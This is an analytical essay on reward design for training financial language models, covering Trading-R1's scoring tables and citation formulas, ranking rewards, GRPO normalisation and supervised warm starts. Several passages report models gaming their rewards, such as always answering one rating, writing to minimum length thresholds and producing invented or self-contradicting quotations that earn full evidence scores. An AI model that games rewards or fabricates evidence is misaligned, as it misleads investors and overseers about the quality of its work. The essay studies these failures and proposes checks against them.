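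Under the scoring table as printed, a model with weak but real forecasting skill may score no higher by using it. Suppose the model can detect a hint that is bullish in 55% of cases labeled "buy" or "strong buy", 45% of those labeled "sell" or "strong sell", and half of those labeled "hold", and is bearish otherwise. After a bearish hint, "buy" still has the highest expected score, at −0.12, compared with −0.30 for "hold" and −0.86 for "sell". For "sell" to beat "buy", a bearish hint would have to be about 3.5 times as likely with a bearish label as with a bullish one, and this one is only 1.2 times as likely. If the table's rows and columns were swapped, always answering "hold" (−0.18) and always answering "buy" (−0.19) would almost tie, and the hint would help the model choose between them.

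Xiao and colleagues had already seen that a model can exploit a reward by always giving the same answer. Their unsuccessful prototype, Trading-R0, included a penalty for the "HOLD hack", their name for answering "hold" when the price moved enough to justify a trade. The final table also penalises "hold" on dates with a clear direction. The researchers acknowledge a structural bias towards buying, which they attribute to training on large companies during a bull market, but the scores would also favour buying.

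### The same decision earns the same reward

Better labels and a better table of scores would still not reach the analysis. Write $M$ for the table, $\hat d_i$ for the rating in rollout $i$ and $d^*$ for the label. The outcome reward is

$$r_i = M(\hat d_i,\, d^*)$$

All rollouts for one prompt share the same $d^*$, so rollouts with the same rating must get the same outcome reward. This is why the earlier "buy" that misread the interest bill as profit scored as well as the others, and changing the numbers in the table could not have given them different rewards.

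If every rollout says "buy", they all get the same outcome reward. This happens more often as training makes the model more consistent, so the outcome reward has less and less influence on a model that has settled on one rating, whether or not its analysis is good. Trading-R1's total reward also includes scores for structure and for citing evidence, which can differ between such rollouts but may not measure the quality of the analysis.

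GRPO also discards much of the detail in the table. When a group contains only two ratings, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between their scores, as it did for forecasts of 90% and 100%, and leaves only which rating scored higher. In a group of "buy" and "hold" rollouts, "buy" scores higher for 47% of the labels and "hold" for 53%. A model with no information would therefore move towards "hold" on average, even though "buy" has the higher expected reward. Variation in the structure and evidence scores would weaken this effect in practice, but a developer still can't assume that training will favour the rating with the highest expected reward.

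Sound analysis can therefore win out only over many prompts, and whether it does depends on how many separate outcomes the training data contain.

### How many outcomes are enough?

Take a method of analysis that is right 55% of the time and one that is right 50% of the time. A standard calculation gives the number of independent cases needed for each method to tell them apart:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.55\times0.45+0.50\times0.50)}{(0.55-0.50)^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

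The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

Trading-R1's roughly 100,000 examples come from only about 4,950 pairs of date and ticker, covering 354 trading days and 14 tickers. Xiao and colleagues make about 20 versions of each pair by changing which information appears and in what order. This helps the model cope with missing information, but all 20 versions share one label. If a stock rose because of a takeover rumour, training rewards "buy" in all 20 versions for the same lucky outcome.

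The 4,950 pairs also overlap. Monday's seven-day return shares most of its days with Tuesday's, and 354 days contain only about 50 separate seven-day periods. The tickers tend to move together too, and two of them are index funds that hold most of the other companies. As an illustration, suppose that being right about one ticker has a correlation of 0.3 with being right about another on the same date. Fourteen tickers then provide about as much information as three independent ones:

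$$\frac{14}{1+13\times0.3}\approx 2.9$$

That leaves the equivalent of about 140 independent cases, less than a tenth of what each method needs. The exact figure depends on the assumed correlation, and overlapping periods add a little information. A method that predicted which stocks would beat the others, instead of which would rise, would also be less affected by common market moves. But even 700 cases, the count if tickers were uncorrelated, would be too few.

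Training can shift a model towards a better method before anyone could prove that the method is better. With this little data, though, it can just as easily shift the model towards a worse method that happened to suit 2024 and early 2025. If the labels use past returns, they are almost free of noise and the model can learn them quickly, but they teach it to describe a trend. If a model matched the direction of these labels 80% of the time, a developer should suspect the labels before crediting the model.

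### Ranking many assets at once

Deng and colleagues get more information out of each week by asking for a ranking. Their model reads a summary of the past week's news and puts 15 exchange-traded funds in order of expected return over the next week. These funds trade like shares, and each holds a basket of assets such as technology companies or gold. The program compares the model's order with the actual one using Spearman's rank correlation,

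$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a fund's predicted and actual rank and $n$ is 15. A perfect order gives 1, a reversed one gives −1, and random orders average 0.

There are about 1.3 trillion ways to order 15 funds, so a reward given only for the exact order is almost always zero. In a training run that Deng and colleagues examined, every response earned zero under such a reward, so the model learned nothing. The ranking reward solved this problem by giving about 99.5% of responses a nonzero score. Two rollouts will also rarely give the same order, so ties are less of a problem than with five ratings.

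But the reward still ignores the analysis. Deng and colleagues also changed the correlation before using it as the reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the ranking is invalid}\\ \dfrac{1}{1+e^{-\rho}} & \text{if } \rho > 0\\ \rho & \text{if } \rho \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A ranking with a correlation of −0.01 earns a reward of −0.01, one with a correlation of +0.01 earns 0.50, and a perfect ranking earns 0.73. Crossing zero therefore adds more than twice as much reward as all further improvement. This is a bad place for a jump because luck often moves the correlation across zero. For random orderings of 15 funds, the correlation has a standard deviation of 0.27.

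Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion parameters, first on example rankings with reasoning and then with the ranking reward, using news from 2010 to 2019. They tested it on 314 weeks from 2020 to 2025, and its average correlation was 0.018. A fixed optimisation procedure turned each ranking into a portfolio.

| Ranking used | Rank correlation | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
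| After example rankings only | 0.014 | 0.532 |
| Then trained with the exact-order reward | 0.013 | 0.436 |
| Then trained with the ranking reward | 0.018 | 0.689 |
| Random order | 0.005 | 0.070 |
| Trained model's order, reversed | −0.018 | 0.119 |
| Actual order, known in advance | 1.000 | 7.653 |

Deng and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.015 to 0.021 for the correlation of 0.018. The interval covers variation between five runs of the model but not luck in the market, because all five runs used the same 314 weeks. Dividing 0.27 by the square root of 314 gives a standard error of about 0.015 from market luck, so the correlation is only 1.2 standard errors above zero.

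The exact-order row also helps in judging the noise. If that reward taught the model nothing, as the examined run suggests, the first two rows describe practically the same model, yet their Sharpe ratios differ by 0.10. The ranking reward's gain over the first row is 0.16. The random and reversed orders show that the portfolio procedure responds to the ranking it receives, but the reversed order had a higher Sharpe ratio than the random one when it should have done worse.

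The evidence that the model used the news is also mixed. Removing the news cut the Sharpe ratio from 0.689 to 0.271. But with neither the news nor the date, the rank correlation was still 0.012, two-thirds of its value with both. When Deng and colleagues reversed the good and bad news in the summaries, the correlation fell by 0.021, to just below zero. The same change lowered the untrained model's correlation by 0.029, so training does not seem to have made the model more responsive to the content of the news.

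Most of the test weeks came before the base model's release in April 2025, so the model may have remembered some prices from training. To address this, Deng and colleagues ran a separate test on June to December 2025. A version of the model reached a correlation of 0.047 and a Sharpe ratio of 1.16, the best of the four models they compared. This is encouraging, but with only about 30 weeks of data, the correlation has a standard error of 0.05, about as large as the correlation itself.

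In one test, Deng and colleagues removed the written reasoning from the examples used in the first training stage and kept only the final rankings. The model did slightly better without the reasoning, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.568 instead of 0.532. The difference is too small to show that the reasoning does harm, but imitating it had no visible benefit.

They also applied the whole procedure to 24 individual stocks. Before training, 99.4% of the model's responses were not valid rankings. After the example stage, 5.2% were invalid, and after the ranking reward, 10.6%. The final model's annual return was 15.3%, up from 13.8% after the examples alone. But its Kendall correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was −0.012, meaning it ordered slightly fewer than half of the pairs correctly. Training clearly taught the model to write a complete list of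 the stocks, but the higher return is hard to attribute to better ranking because the ranking was no better than chance.

One week's outcome reveals little about the quality of the analysis behind it. In August 2021, the model read bad news about fossil fuels and ranked energy and commodities last. They were the two best performers, and the correlation was −0.81. It is reasonable to interpret bad news negatively, but in training this reward would have counted against every sentence of the analysis. In August 2024, the model read the news as favourable to risky assets, and its correlation was 0.86. Deng and colleagues chose these weeks as extremes, so they are not typical, but neither reward reflects how well the model argued.

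### When better labels lead to worse trades

A model can learn to predict its label well and still trade badly. In *The Losing Winner* (Jang, Kim and Zhang, 2025), the source of the trading loss mentioned earlier, accuracy rose while returns fell. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, daily Bitcoin prices, trading volume and technical indicators, and had it classify the next day as bullish, bearish or "consolidation", meaning no clear move. They trained it first on past examples with the correct labels, then with GRPO. The reward scored both the classification and the format as either right or wrong.

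Jang and colleagues compared the trained model with the original one in a trading simulation. According to Wang and colleagues, a fixed rule turned the predictions into trades, so erratic decisions about when to trade cannot explain the 14.8% loss. Jang and colleagues blame the reward, which did not account for risk or the size of price moves.

This mistake is expensive with Bitcoin because its price can move sharply within a week. *An Adaptive Multi Agent Bitcoin Trading System* (2025) gives two examples from 2021: a rise from about $29,000 to over $40,000 in less than a week in January, and a fall of nearly 30% within a week in May. A right-or-wrong reward counts a day in either of those weeks the same as a day when the price barely crossed the line between "consolidation" and "bullish". If 60 days in 100 are quiet, a model that always answers "consolidation" will be right 60% of the time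 and miss every large move.

Jang and colleagues describe the result as both reward hacking and mismatch. Mismatch seems more accurate, because the model learned the task it was given, and that task was a poor stand-in for making money. The experiment covers one small model and one asset, so some of the loss may be bad luck. It is still a useful counterexample to the idea that predicting a market label more accurately always makes a model a better investor.

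Trading-R1's table is a partial remedy, since it penalizes confusing "strong buy" with "strong sell" more than confusing "buy" with "hold". The prototype Trading-R0 went further, with a reward that used excess returns, ignored small moves, limited the effect of very large ones and subtracted trading costs. Xiao and colleagues abandoned it because training was unstable, which they attribute to mixing format and outcome rewards in a single stage, so its failure is weak evidence against that choice of target. Trade-R1 rewards the ten-day excess return itself. Any reward that depends on the size of returns is closer to what an investor wants, but a few large moves then account for much of the total, so a developer needs even more independent cases to tell skill from luck.

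## Rewarding the structure of the written analysis

A program can distinguish two rollouts that give the same rating only if it scores the text as well as the decision. The easiest way is to count visible features such as sections, bullet points and citation marks, and Trading-R1 does this in unusual detail. Xiao and colleagues published the formulas and two complete sample outputs, so a reader can score an actual investment thesis by hand and check whether its analysis is good.

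### What Trading-R1's formulas count

Trading-R1 writes its thesis in tagged sections, such as fundamentals, news and risk, followed by a conclusion. The structure reward is

$$R_{\text{structure}} = 0.6\,R_{\text{count}} + 0.4\,\bar R_{\text{layout}}$$

$R_{\text{count}}$ is 1 if there are five to seven sections before the conclusion. Four sections get 0.56 and eight get 0.85. $\bar R_{\text{layout}}$ is the average, over the sections, of

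$$R_{\text{layout}} = 0.3\,[\text{header}] + 0.4\,[\text{bullets}] + 0.2\,[\text{bold}] + 0.1\,[\text{table}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. A section of fewer than 50 words gets 0.2 whatever its layout. Any longer section gets the full 1.0 if it has a header, a bullet point, something in bold and a table, even if every number in the table is wrong.

The evidence reward has a more ambitious purpose. Earlier versions of the model invented facts, and Xiao and colleagues found that a small model became less faithful to its long input as its reasoning grew longer. They therefore wanted each bullet to contain an opinion, then a quotation in italics, then a source formatted like computer code:

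$$R_{\text{bullet}} = 0.4\,R_{\text{opinion}} + 0.35\,[\text{quotation}] + 0.25\,[\text{source}]$$

The opinion is whatever text comes before the first citation mark. $R_{\text{opinion}}$ is 1 if this text has 15 to 90 words and the bullet has both a quotation and a source. If either the quotation or the source is missing, $R_{\text{opinion}}$ is at most 0.3.

A program can calculate all of this without access to the model's input, and any words in italics count as a quotation. The score therefore cannot depend on whether the quotation appears in the input, whether the source exists, or whether the quotation supports the opinion.

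The bullet scores then combine into a score for the section:

$$R_{\text{section}} = 0.3\,R_{\text{bullets}} + 0.7\,H$$

$R_{\text{bullets}}$ is 1 for four to seven bullets and lower outside that range. $H$ is the harmonic mean of the bullet scores, an average that one low value pulls down sharply. The evidence reward for the whole thesis is the harmonic mean of its section scores.

This choice of average has an awkward effect. Suppose a section already has three fully cited bullets, and the model has a fourth point to make that no single passage in the input supports. It might be a sound inference from several facts, which is much of what an analyst is paid for. The model has three options:

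| What the model does with the fourth point | Section score |
|---|---|
| Includes it with an invented quotation and source | 1.00 |
| Leaves it out | 0.93 |
| Includes it without a citation | 0.55 |

The reward gives the highest score for inventing a quotation and by far the lowest for admitting that there is none, so it can encourage the invention it was meant to reduce. Xiao and colleagues do not report how many quotations were false before and after this stage of training, so it is unclear whether the reward increased or reduced them in practice.

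### A full score for a bullet that contradicts itself

One of the two samples is a thesis on Microsoft from the beginning of May 2025. A bullet in its technical section gives the opinion that the shares are in a clear bullish trend and lists as evidence the price, $423.92, and two moving averages, $388.54 over 50 days and $411.72 over 200 days, "with the 50 EMA now above the 200 SMA (golden cross)". A golden cross occurs when the 50-day average rises above the 200-day average, and many traders treat it as a signal to buy. But in the bullet's own figures, the 50-day average is below the 200-day average, so there is no golden cross.

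The opinion is 22 words long, and a quotation and a source follow it. Assuming the model used the required markup, the bullet scores

$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.35 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 1 = 1.0$$

In the reasoning trace before the thesis, the model lists both averages correctly and doesn't mention a golden cross. The mistake first appears in the thesis, where the model needed a quotation. The model probably wrote the quoted sentence itself, because the prompts supply indicators as lists of values with short descriptions. The table below the bullets repeats the golden cross claim, and including a table adds 0.1 to the section's layout score.

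A second bullet describes Microsoft's valuation as reasonable and puts its price-earnings ratio, the share price divided by a year's earnings per share, at about 47. The model divided $424 by $9, using an earnings figure dated 31 March 2025 that it assumed covered a full year. Microsoft's *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator, gives diluted earnings per share of $3.46 for the three months to that date and $9.99 for the nine months. The thesis's $9 is almost certainly the nine-month figure with its decimals cut off. This would also explain the model's figure of $10 for basic earnings per share, which the filing gives as $10.03.

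| Earnings per share | Price-earnings ratio at $424 |
|---|---|
| $9, as in the thesis | 47.1 |
| $9.99, the actual nine-month figure | 42.4 |
| $13.32, the nine-month figure scaled up to a year | 31.8 |

In the trace, the model first divided the price by one quarter's earnings, $3.21, and got about 132, which it judged too high. It then considered a ratio of about 12 before settling on 47 as "more reasonable". Dividing the price by four times $3.21 would have given 33, close to the right answer. The thesis also calls the result a forward ratio, which would need forecast earnings. This bullet, too, scores 1.0.

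A third bullet reports that shareholders' equity rose to $321.9 billion in March from $203.5 billion in December, an increase of 58% in one quarter. In Microsoft's accounts, $203.5 billion is the December figure for retained earnings, which is only one part of equity. Total equity in December was $302.7 billion, so the actual increase was about 6%. The opinion stated in the same bullet includes the $302.7 billion figure. The input may have caused this mistake by listing several parts of equity under one label. That would explain why the model describes equity in the trace as growing from negative to positive values, since one part of Microsoft's equity was negative.

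All 26 bullets in the six analysis sections have an opinion of acceptable length, a quotation and a source, so with the right markup the thesis earns a perfect evidence reward, including for these three bullets. The formula ignores tables, so it doesn't penalize the thesis for giving annual revenue growth as 5.5% in one table and 15.3% in another.

There are also signs that the model writes just enough to meet the scoring thresholds. The 26 opinions run from 15 to 22 words, and six have exactly 15, the minimum for full credit. This is only suggestive, because the example theses the model first imitated may have had similar lengths, and the program may count the label "Supporting evidence" that follows each opinion. In the other sample, a thesis on the chipmaker Broadcom, the risk section has four bullets, the minimum for a full count. The first and last both warn that debt makes the company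 vulnerable to higher interest rates, and both cite the figure of 36.8% of assets. Without the repeated bullet, the section would have three bullets and score 0.93.

The two samples show that an analysis can get a perfect score for evidence even when that evidence contains basic mistakes. Two samples are too few to show how common such mistakes are, though a developer would normally publish good examples. Many of the figures in the Microsoft thesis do match the company's accounts.

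### How stricter templates failed

Trading-R1's prototype, Trading-R0, had stricter rules. It also scored the layout of the reasoning trace, and its limits were much narrower. With it, Xiao and colleagues wanted to test whether strict control of both the trace and the thesis could force the model to reason well.

| Feature | Trading-R0, strict version | Trading-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of the reasoning trace | Five to seven sections of similar length | No rule |
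| Full credit for section length | 160 to 220 words | At least 50 words |
| Full credit for opinion length | 16 to 30 words | 15 to 90 words |
| Bullets per section of the thesis | Three to six | Four to seven |

The outputs looked tidy, but many had almost no content. Traces became short and repetitive, and whole sections consisted of stock phrases or padding. Some outputs had perfect headers, section lengths and bullets, but their investment analysis was nonsensical or missing.

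The scoring rules help explain this. Each section of the trace lost 0.01 from its length score for every word above 220, so a 300-word section scored 0.2, less than the 0.3 for a 50-word stub. Another term fell as the sections became less equal in length, so a model that found one important problem and examined it at length lost reward twice. A separate term, as printed, rises to almost 0.75 as the trace approaches 800 words and then drops to 0.5. The drop may be a misprint, but if the code did the same, it also rewarded the model for stopping early.

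Trading-R0 was also trained on the format and outcome rewards in a single stage. According to Xiao and colleagues, the model oscillated between fitting the template and making noisy guesses about the market, and its reward curves spiked and fell.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a plausible explanation. Suppose all eight rollouts for a prompt end in a "buy" rating, and so get the same outcome reward, but two of them leave out one table in one of seven sections. The missing table lowers the structure reward by only 0.006. If nothing else differs, the six complete rollouts still get an advantage of +0.58 and the other two get −1.73. The advantages would be exactly the same for a prompt where the layouts are identical but six rollouts give the right rating and two give the wrong one. A missing table in the first group therefore changes the model as much as a wrong rating does in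 the second, so the direction of training can swing from one batch of prompts to the next.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this loss of information in general and found that models tend to maximise the easier reward first. When they trained a small model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. In a similar experiment with a larger model, reducing the weight of the length reward to three-quarters or a half made little difference.

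Their main remedy is to normalise the rewards separately before adding them. In five runs on tool calling, where a model has to write correct requests to other software, this raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76% to 81%. Removing the division by the standard deviation instead left accuracy at 29.3%, but no output had the correct format. In finance, removing the division helped to prevent overconfident forecasts, but a developer who does this should check that the model still learns the format.

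Xiao and colleagues instead taught the goals in separate stages. Trading-R1 first learns to structure its analysis, then to cite sources for its claims, and then to make decisions. Each stage begins with training on example analyses, continues with reinforcement learning, and ends with further training on the model's own outputs that passed a filter. The researchers also loosened the limits, as the table above shows, and gave partial credit for near misses.

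This is sensible, but Trading-R0 is weak evidence for any particular part of it. Trading-R0 and Trading-R1 differ in their labels, outcome rewards, stages and limits, and Xiao and colleagues did not test these changes one at a time. The separation may also be incomplete. Their appendix defines a total reward that adds the structure, evidence and decision scores, but it does not give the weights. They also list instability from this hybrid reward among Trading-R1's limitations.

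They also warn of the opposite problem, that too much reinforcement learning can erode the format the model learned from examples. This could happen in the decision stage if the structure score has a low weight, because format errors would then barely reduce the reward.

### Why use a template at all?

Templates are still useful. A portfolio manager who reads fifty research notes a day benefits from finding the risks in the same place each time. Xiao and colleagues chose readability over small gains in performance, and they recommend the model for research support instead of high-stakes trading. A consistent format is a large part of the model's value for that use.

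A template also makes errors easier to find. The bullet claiming a golden cross gave both averages, so a few minutes of arithmetic were enough to show that the claim was false. The error would have been harder to catch in a paragraph without numbers. Source labels help in a similar way by showing a reader or a program where to look.

Finally, dividing the analysis into sections allows more detailed training. An expert could label the fundamentals in a set of documents as positive and the insider transactions as negative, and a program could then compare each section of the model's analysis with its label. Xiao and colleagues suggest this for firms with their own annotated research. Unlike an outcome reward, it would reward a model for reading mixed evidence correctly even when the share price later moved against its prediction.

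These benefits require a format that leaves room for analysis. *FinZero* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a much lighter version, training a three-billion-parameter model to predict from charts whether prices or volatility would rise or fall. It rewards correct predictions, the right output format and longer reasoning, up to 200 tokens. The format and length rewards rose quickly and then levelled off, while accuracy improved slowly throughout. This is expected, since the format and length rewards do not depend on the market.

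Accuracy on prices rose from 52.8% to 53.5% with ordinary GRPO, and to 58.9% with the team's variant, which compares results across batches and scales each update by the model's stated confidence. Most of the variant's gain came from the longest forecasts, over 63 periods, where accuracy was 65.9%. Over five periods, accuracy rose only from 54.2% to 54.5%. Long forecasts overlap more and provide fewer independent outcomes, so luck may explain much of the headline gain. Wang and colleagues also did not test the model without the length reward. A model can earn that reward with 200 tokens of either analysis or filler, so there is no reason to credit it with the improvement.

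### Cheap repairs

The most obvious fix is to check that each quotation appears in the input. *FinVerify* (2026), a system for checking the work of financial agents, drops any quotation that is missing from the evidence. In its sample of 190 financial errors, 76% involved a value or field that was absent from the cited source or inconsistent with it. These errors are therefore a good place to start, although a quotation check catches only some of them.

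Trading-R1's formula would need only a small change. If a quotation counts only when it matches the input, the section with an invented fourth quotation scores 0.79 instead of 1.00, and leaving the point out becomes the better choice. The invented source mark still adds to the score, so the program should check sources too. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, does this by basing 40% of its citation reward on the share of citations that match a retrieved passage. The other 60% depends on a model that judges whether the cited text supports the claim.

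Exact matching would also reject many accurate bullets. Much of Trading-R1's input consists of tables, which the model often restates in its own sentences and puts in quotation marks. One example correctly gives revenue of $69.6 billion and a gross margin of 68.7%. A better check would extract each number and compare it with its source field, allowing for rounding. The template could also provide separate places for quotations and the model's own calculations, so that the model doesn't need to present an inference as a quotation.

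The program can then redo the calculations. It would find that 388.54 is not above 411.72. It would also catch a row in the Microsoft thesis that gives the upside to analysts' price targets as 25%, since the highest target it quotes, $480, is only 13% above the share price.

But the price-earnings ratio of 47 would pass both tests if the input contained the $9 figure, as seems likely, because the quotation would match and 424 divided by 9 is 47.1. To catch the error, the program needs the information that the $9 covers nine months and that the ratio requires twelve. *VeriFin* (2026), a system for checking financial claims against company filings, addresses a similar problem, that a program may do the wrong calculation with correct arithmetic. The checking program also needs the missing decimals. *FinVerBench* (2026), a test built from real annual reports with planted errors, found that rounding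 and missing fields limit how well any checker can perform.

Sometimes the source is wrong. Xiao and colleagues found one that gave the price-earnings ratio of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, as 38, and they recommend filtering out such data before training. A quotation check would reward a model for repeating this figure and penalise it for giving the correct one.

*Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) describes a reward for verbatim quotations that a model receives only if its final answer is correct. This works when questions have definite answers, but with a market label it would withhold the reward for accurate quotations whenever the share price moved unexpectedly. In finance, it makes more sense to give the decision reward only to a thesis whose quotations pass the check. A thesis that fails must then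 get the lowest possible score, not zero. Under Trading-R1's decision table, always answering "buy" scores slightly less than zero on average, so if failing scored zero, a model could do better by deliberately including a false quotation to avoid the decision score.

A quotation can also be genuine and on the right subject without supporting the claim. The Microsoft thesis states that legal challenges continue to threaten shareholder value, but the news story it cites is about the company changing law firms in a shareholder case. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, instructs a model to check first that the quoted words appear in the source, and then that they support the specific claim and not just the general topic. The second check requires judgement, so it usually needs another model, which can also make mistakes.

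Checking the quotations in a thesis cannot reveal what it leaves out. The model's trace included recent cuts in analysts' price targets for Microsoft, from above $500 to between $435 and $475. The thesis mentions the cuts but quotes only targets of $470, $475 and $480. Even if these are all accurate and relevant, a reader would not learn that at least one analyst expected the shares to reach only $435, less than 3% above their current price.

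## Supplying example analyses before reinforcement learning

A program that checks quotations can penalize a false one, but it cannot show the model what a complete analysis looks like. Reinforcement learning has the same limit, because it only makes some of the model's own outputs more likely than others. Example analyses can show this, so most developers begin with a supervised warm start. They train the model on prompts paired with finished analyses, making every token of each analysis more probable. This step treats all tokens alike, so the model learns an example's mistakes and stock phrases along with its insights.

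### Why begin with examples?

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail. When Deng and colleagues' untrained model tried to rank 24 stocks, so few of its responses were valid that about 95% of groups of eight would have contained no valid ranking. Training the model on example rankings fixed most of this problem.

According to *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which describes a method that starts with mathematics, strong reasoning systems almost always begin with some supervised examples. Xiao and colleagues write that their models relied on superficial rules and produced incoherent theses without a warm start, but give no measurements.

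Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, did measure the effect. Their model looks up prices, indicators and news about a company in the S&P 500, then forecasts the stock's return. A forecast in the wrong direction scores 0, and one in the right direction scores up to 100, depending on how close it is to the actual return. For example, a forecast of a 3% rise scores 75 if the stock rises 5%.

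An untrained model with eight billion parameters scored 24.0. Reinforcement learning alone raised the score to 25.3, training on example analyses alone to 40.7, and both together to 47.0. The untrained model typically made four look-ups before forecasting, compared with 19 after training on examples. Reinforcement learning cannot easily reward thorough investigation if the model almost never attempts it.

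However, much of the gain from examples came from making bigger forecasts. The share of forecasts with the right direction rose only from 65.1% to 68.4%, while the average score of those forecasts rose from 36.8 to 59.5. Guo and colleagues also multiplied the untrained model's forecasts by a fixed factor for each forecasting period, which raised its score to 34.2 and achieved about three-fifths of the gain from examples. A basic momentum rule scored 42.0, slightly more than the model trained only on examples.

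Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* that the structure of example traces mattered much more than the content of individual steps. Models trained on traces with wrong answers performed nearly as well as those trained on correct ones. In mathematics, a reliable reward can correct bad content during reinforcement learning. A market reward is much noisier, so mistakes in financial examples are more likely to persist.

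### Trading-R1's "reverse reasoning distillation"

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Xiao and colleagues wanted to distil the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, but these models return a conclusion without their full reasoning. They therefore reconstructed plausible reasoning in four steps:

1. o3-mini or o4-mini reads the data about a stock on one date and recommends a trade.
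2. A second model, the planner, reads the same data and the recommendation, and infers the main steps that could connect them.
3. A small model such as GPT-4.1-nano expands these steps, explaining how each kind of data contributes to the decision.
4. A program joins the pieces into one trace.

The result justifies the recommendation but may have little to do with how o3-mini reached it. If o3-mini recommended buying because of strong revenue, the planner could attribute the decision to a moving average. The third step may also make the evidence look too consistent. A model that has to explain how the accounts, news and prices each contribute to a "buy" may play down the accounts if they are weak. The student model then gets little practice at weighing conflicting evidence, which is much of an analyst's job.

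Xiao and colleagues also do not explain what they did when the teacher's recommendation disagreed with the market label. They write that each thesis supports a decision consistent with the label, but their procedure starts from the teacher's recommendation, and they did not filter out poor examples in the first training stage. If wrong recommendations stayed in, the student learned to argue for them. If the label replaced them, the thesis had to explain a price move that the data may have given no reason to expect.

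### When can a justification teach analysis?

Writing an explanation from a known answer works well when sound reasoning can lead to that answer. A mathematics teacher who knows the solution can explain it better than one who is guessing. *TraceForge* (2026) describes two such methods. STaR gives a model correct answers to guide its explanations, and Trace Inversion reconstructs reasoning traces from questions and answers. Training on reconstructed traces worked better than training on answers alone, and sometimes better than training on the original traces.

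The input may not contain enough evidence to predict a share price by sound reasoning. If the price rose because of an unforeseeable takeover rumour, a writer who has to justify "buy" will still find reasons in the input, and the model trained on that analysis will learn to treat them as reasons to buy. The analysis can still teach skills that do not depend on the rating, such as finding the interest bill and comparing it with profit, but it teaches good judgement only if the evidence supported the decision.

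Guo and colleagues tried to meet this condition. They selected past cases in which they judged that the evidence available at the time supported the later price move. A teacher model that knew the outcome then wrote 4,420 example investigations. The team removed 512 that contained future information and 277 with unreasonable forecasting. Future information is a risk of this method because a student model trained on such examples could learn to invent facts that nobody knew on the decision date.

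They also compared different kinds of examples on a validation set:

| Examples used for training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 22.87 |
| Teacher did not know the outcome, all examples | 34.06 |
| Teacher did not know the outcome, correct forecasts only | 39.58 |
| Teacher knew the outcome, all examples | 38.12 |
| Teacher knew the outcome, filtered as above | 42.35 |

Showing the teacher the outcome added 4.1 points without filtering and 2.8 points with it. Filtering out bad examples added 5.5 points when the teacher was not shown the outcome and 4.2 when it was. This is decent evidence that answer-first examples can improve forecasts, and that filtering helps at least as much as showing the teacher the answer.

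The test was favourable, though, because Guo and colleagues selected the validation and main test cases in the same way as the training cases. An investor cannot select cases this way, because it requires knowing what the price did next. In the latest test period, only 130 of 412 candidates passed the selection. On those 130, the eight-billion-parameter model scored 46.5 after both kinds of training, ahead of the momentum rule's 42.5. On all 412, the model scored 25.9, below the rule's 28.3.

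### What Trading-R1's ablation shows

Xiao and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see how much they contribute. They compared the full Trading-R1 with a version trained only on examples and one trained only with reinforcement learning. The table gives cumulative returns from June to August 2024, with simple averages added.

| Asset | Untrained Qwen-4B | Examples only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
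|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −1.59% | 7.42% | 3.27% | 8.08% |
| Apple | −0.81% | −2.37% | 4.04% | 5.82% |
| Microsoft | −1.45% | −0.24% | −0.18% | 2.38% |
| Amazon | −2.90% | 1.93% | −0.05% | 5.39% |
| Meta | 1.32% | 2.52% | −0.18% | 5.12% |
| SPY, an index fund | −1.33% | 1.78% | 1.85% | 3.34% |
| Average | −1.1% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 5.0% |

The full model did better than both partial versions on all six assets, which is encouraging, although three months of returns on related assets are not enough to rank models reliably. The order of the two partial versions is much less certain. Without Nvidia, the average falls to 0.7% for the version trained only on examples and 1.1% for the version trained only with reinforcement learning.

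The ablation also provides little evidence that reinforcement learning needs examples first. Xiao and colleagues probably started from Qwen-4B. If so, examples alone added about 3.0 percentage points, reinforcement learning alone added about 2.6, and the two together added 6.1, only slightly more than their sum. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, reinforcement learning achieved very little without examples.

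The student probably did not earn its returns by copying good decisions from its teachers, since o3-mini lost an average of 0.7% in the same test and o4-mini lost 1.5%. The version trained only on examples may have done better because the market labels influenced its examples, it gave valid decisions more often, or it was lucky. Untrained GPT-4.1 made 3.2%, more than either partial version.

Xiao and colleagues reported these returns without any measure of reasoning quality, such as how often each version's claims were accurate or its ratings followed from its evidence. A version could therefore have improved its returns while its analysis got worse. They also did not train a version on the ratings without the theses, which would have helped show whether the reconstructed reasoning was useful. Deng and colleagues ran that kind of test on their example rankings and found no visible benefit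 from the reasoning.

### Textbook questions with shuffled answers

*Learning to Trade Like an Expert* (Pan and Liew, 2026) uses no market labels. GPT-4o wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten trading textbooks and 400 from S&P 500 price data. One question describes a falling price with an indicator that suggests a reversal, and asks for the most prudent action. Three other models answered each question independently. All three agreed on 1,139 answers, two agreed on another 158, and human experts settled the remaining 103.

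The "correct" answer is therefore what informed judges would recommend, regardless of what the price did next. This removes market luck from the training data, but a model that learns conventional advice perfectly can still lose money if the advice is bad.

GPT-4o then wrote a trace for each verified answer. The trace describes the market, states the goal and constraints, explains why the chosen option is better than the others, and sets out a trading plan. These traces were also written after the answer was chosen, but here the question should support the answer. The model must also compare the answer with alternatives, which Trading-R1's procedure does not explicitly require.

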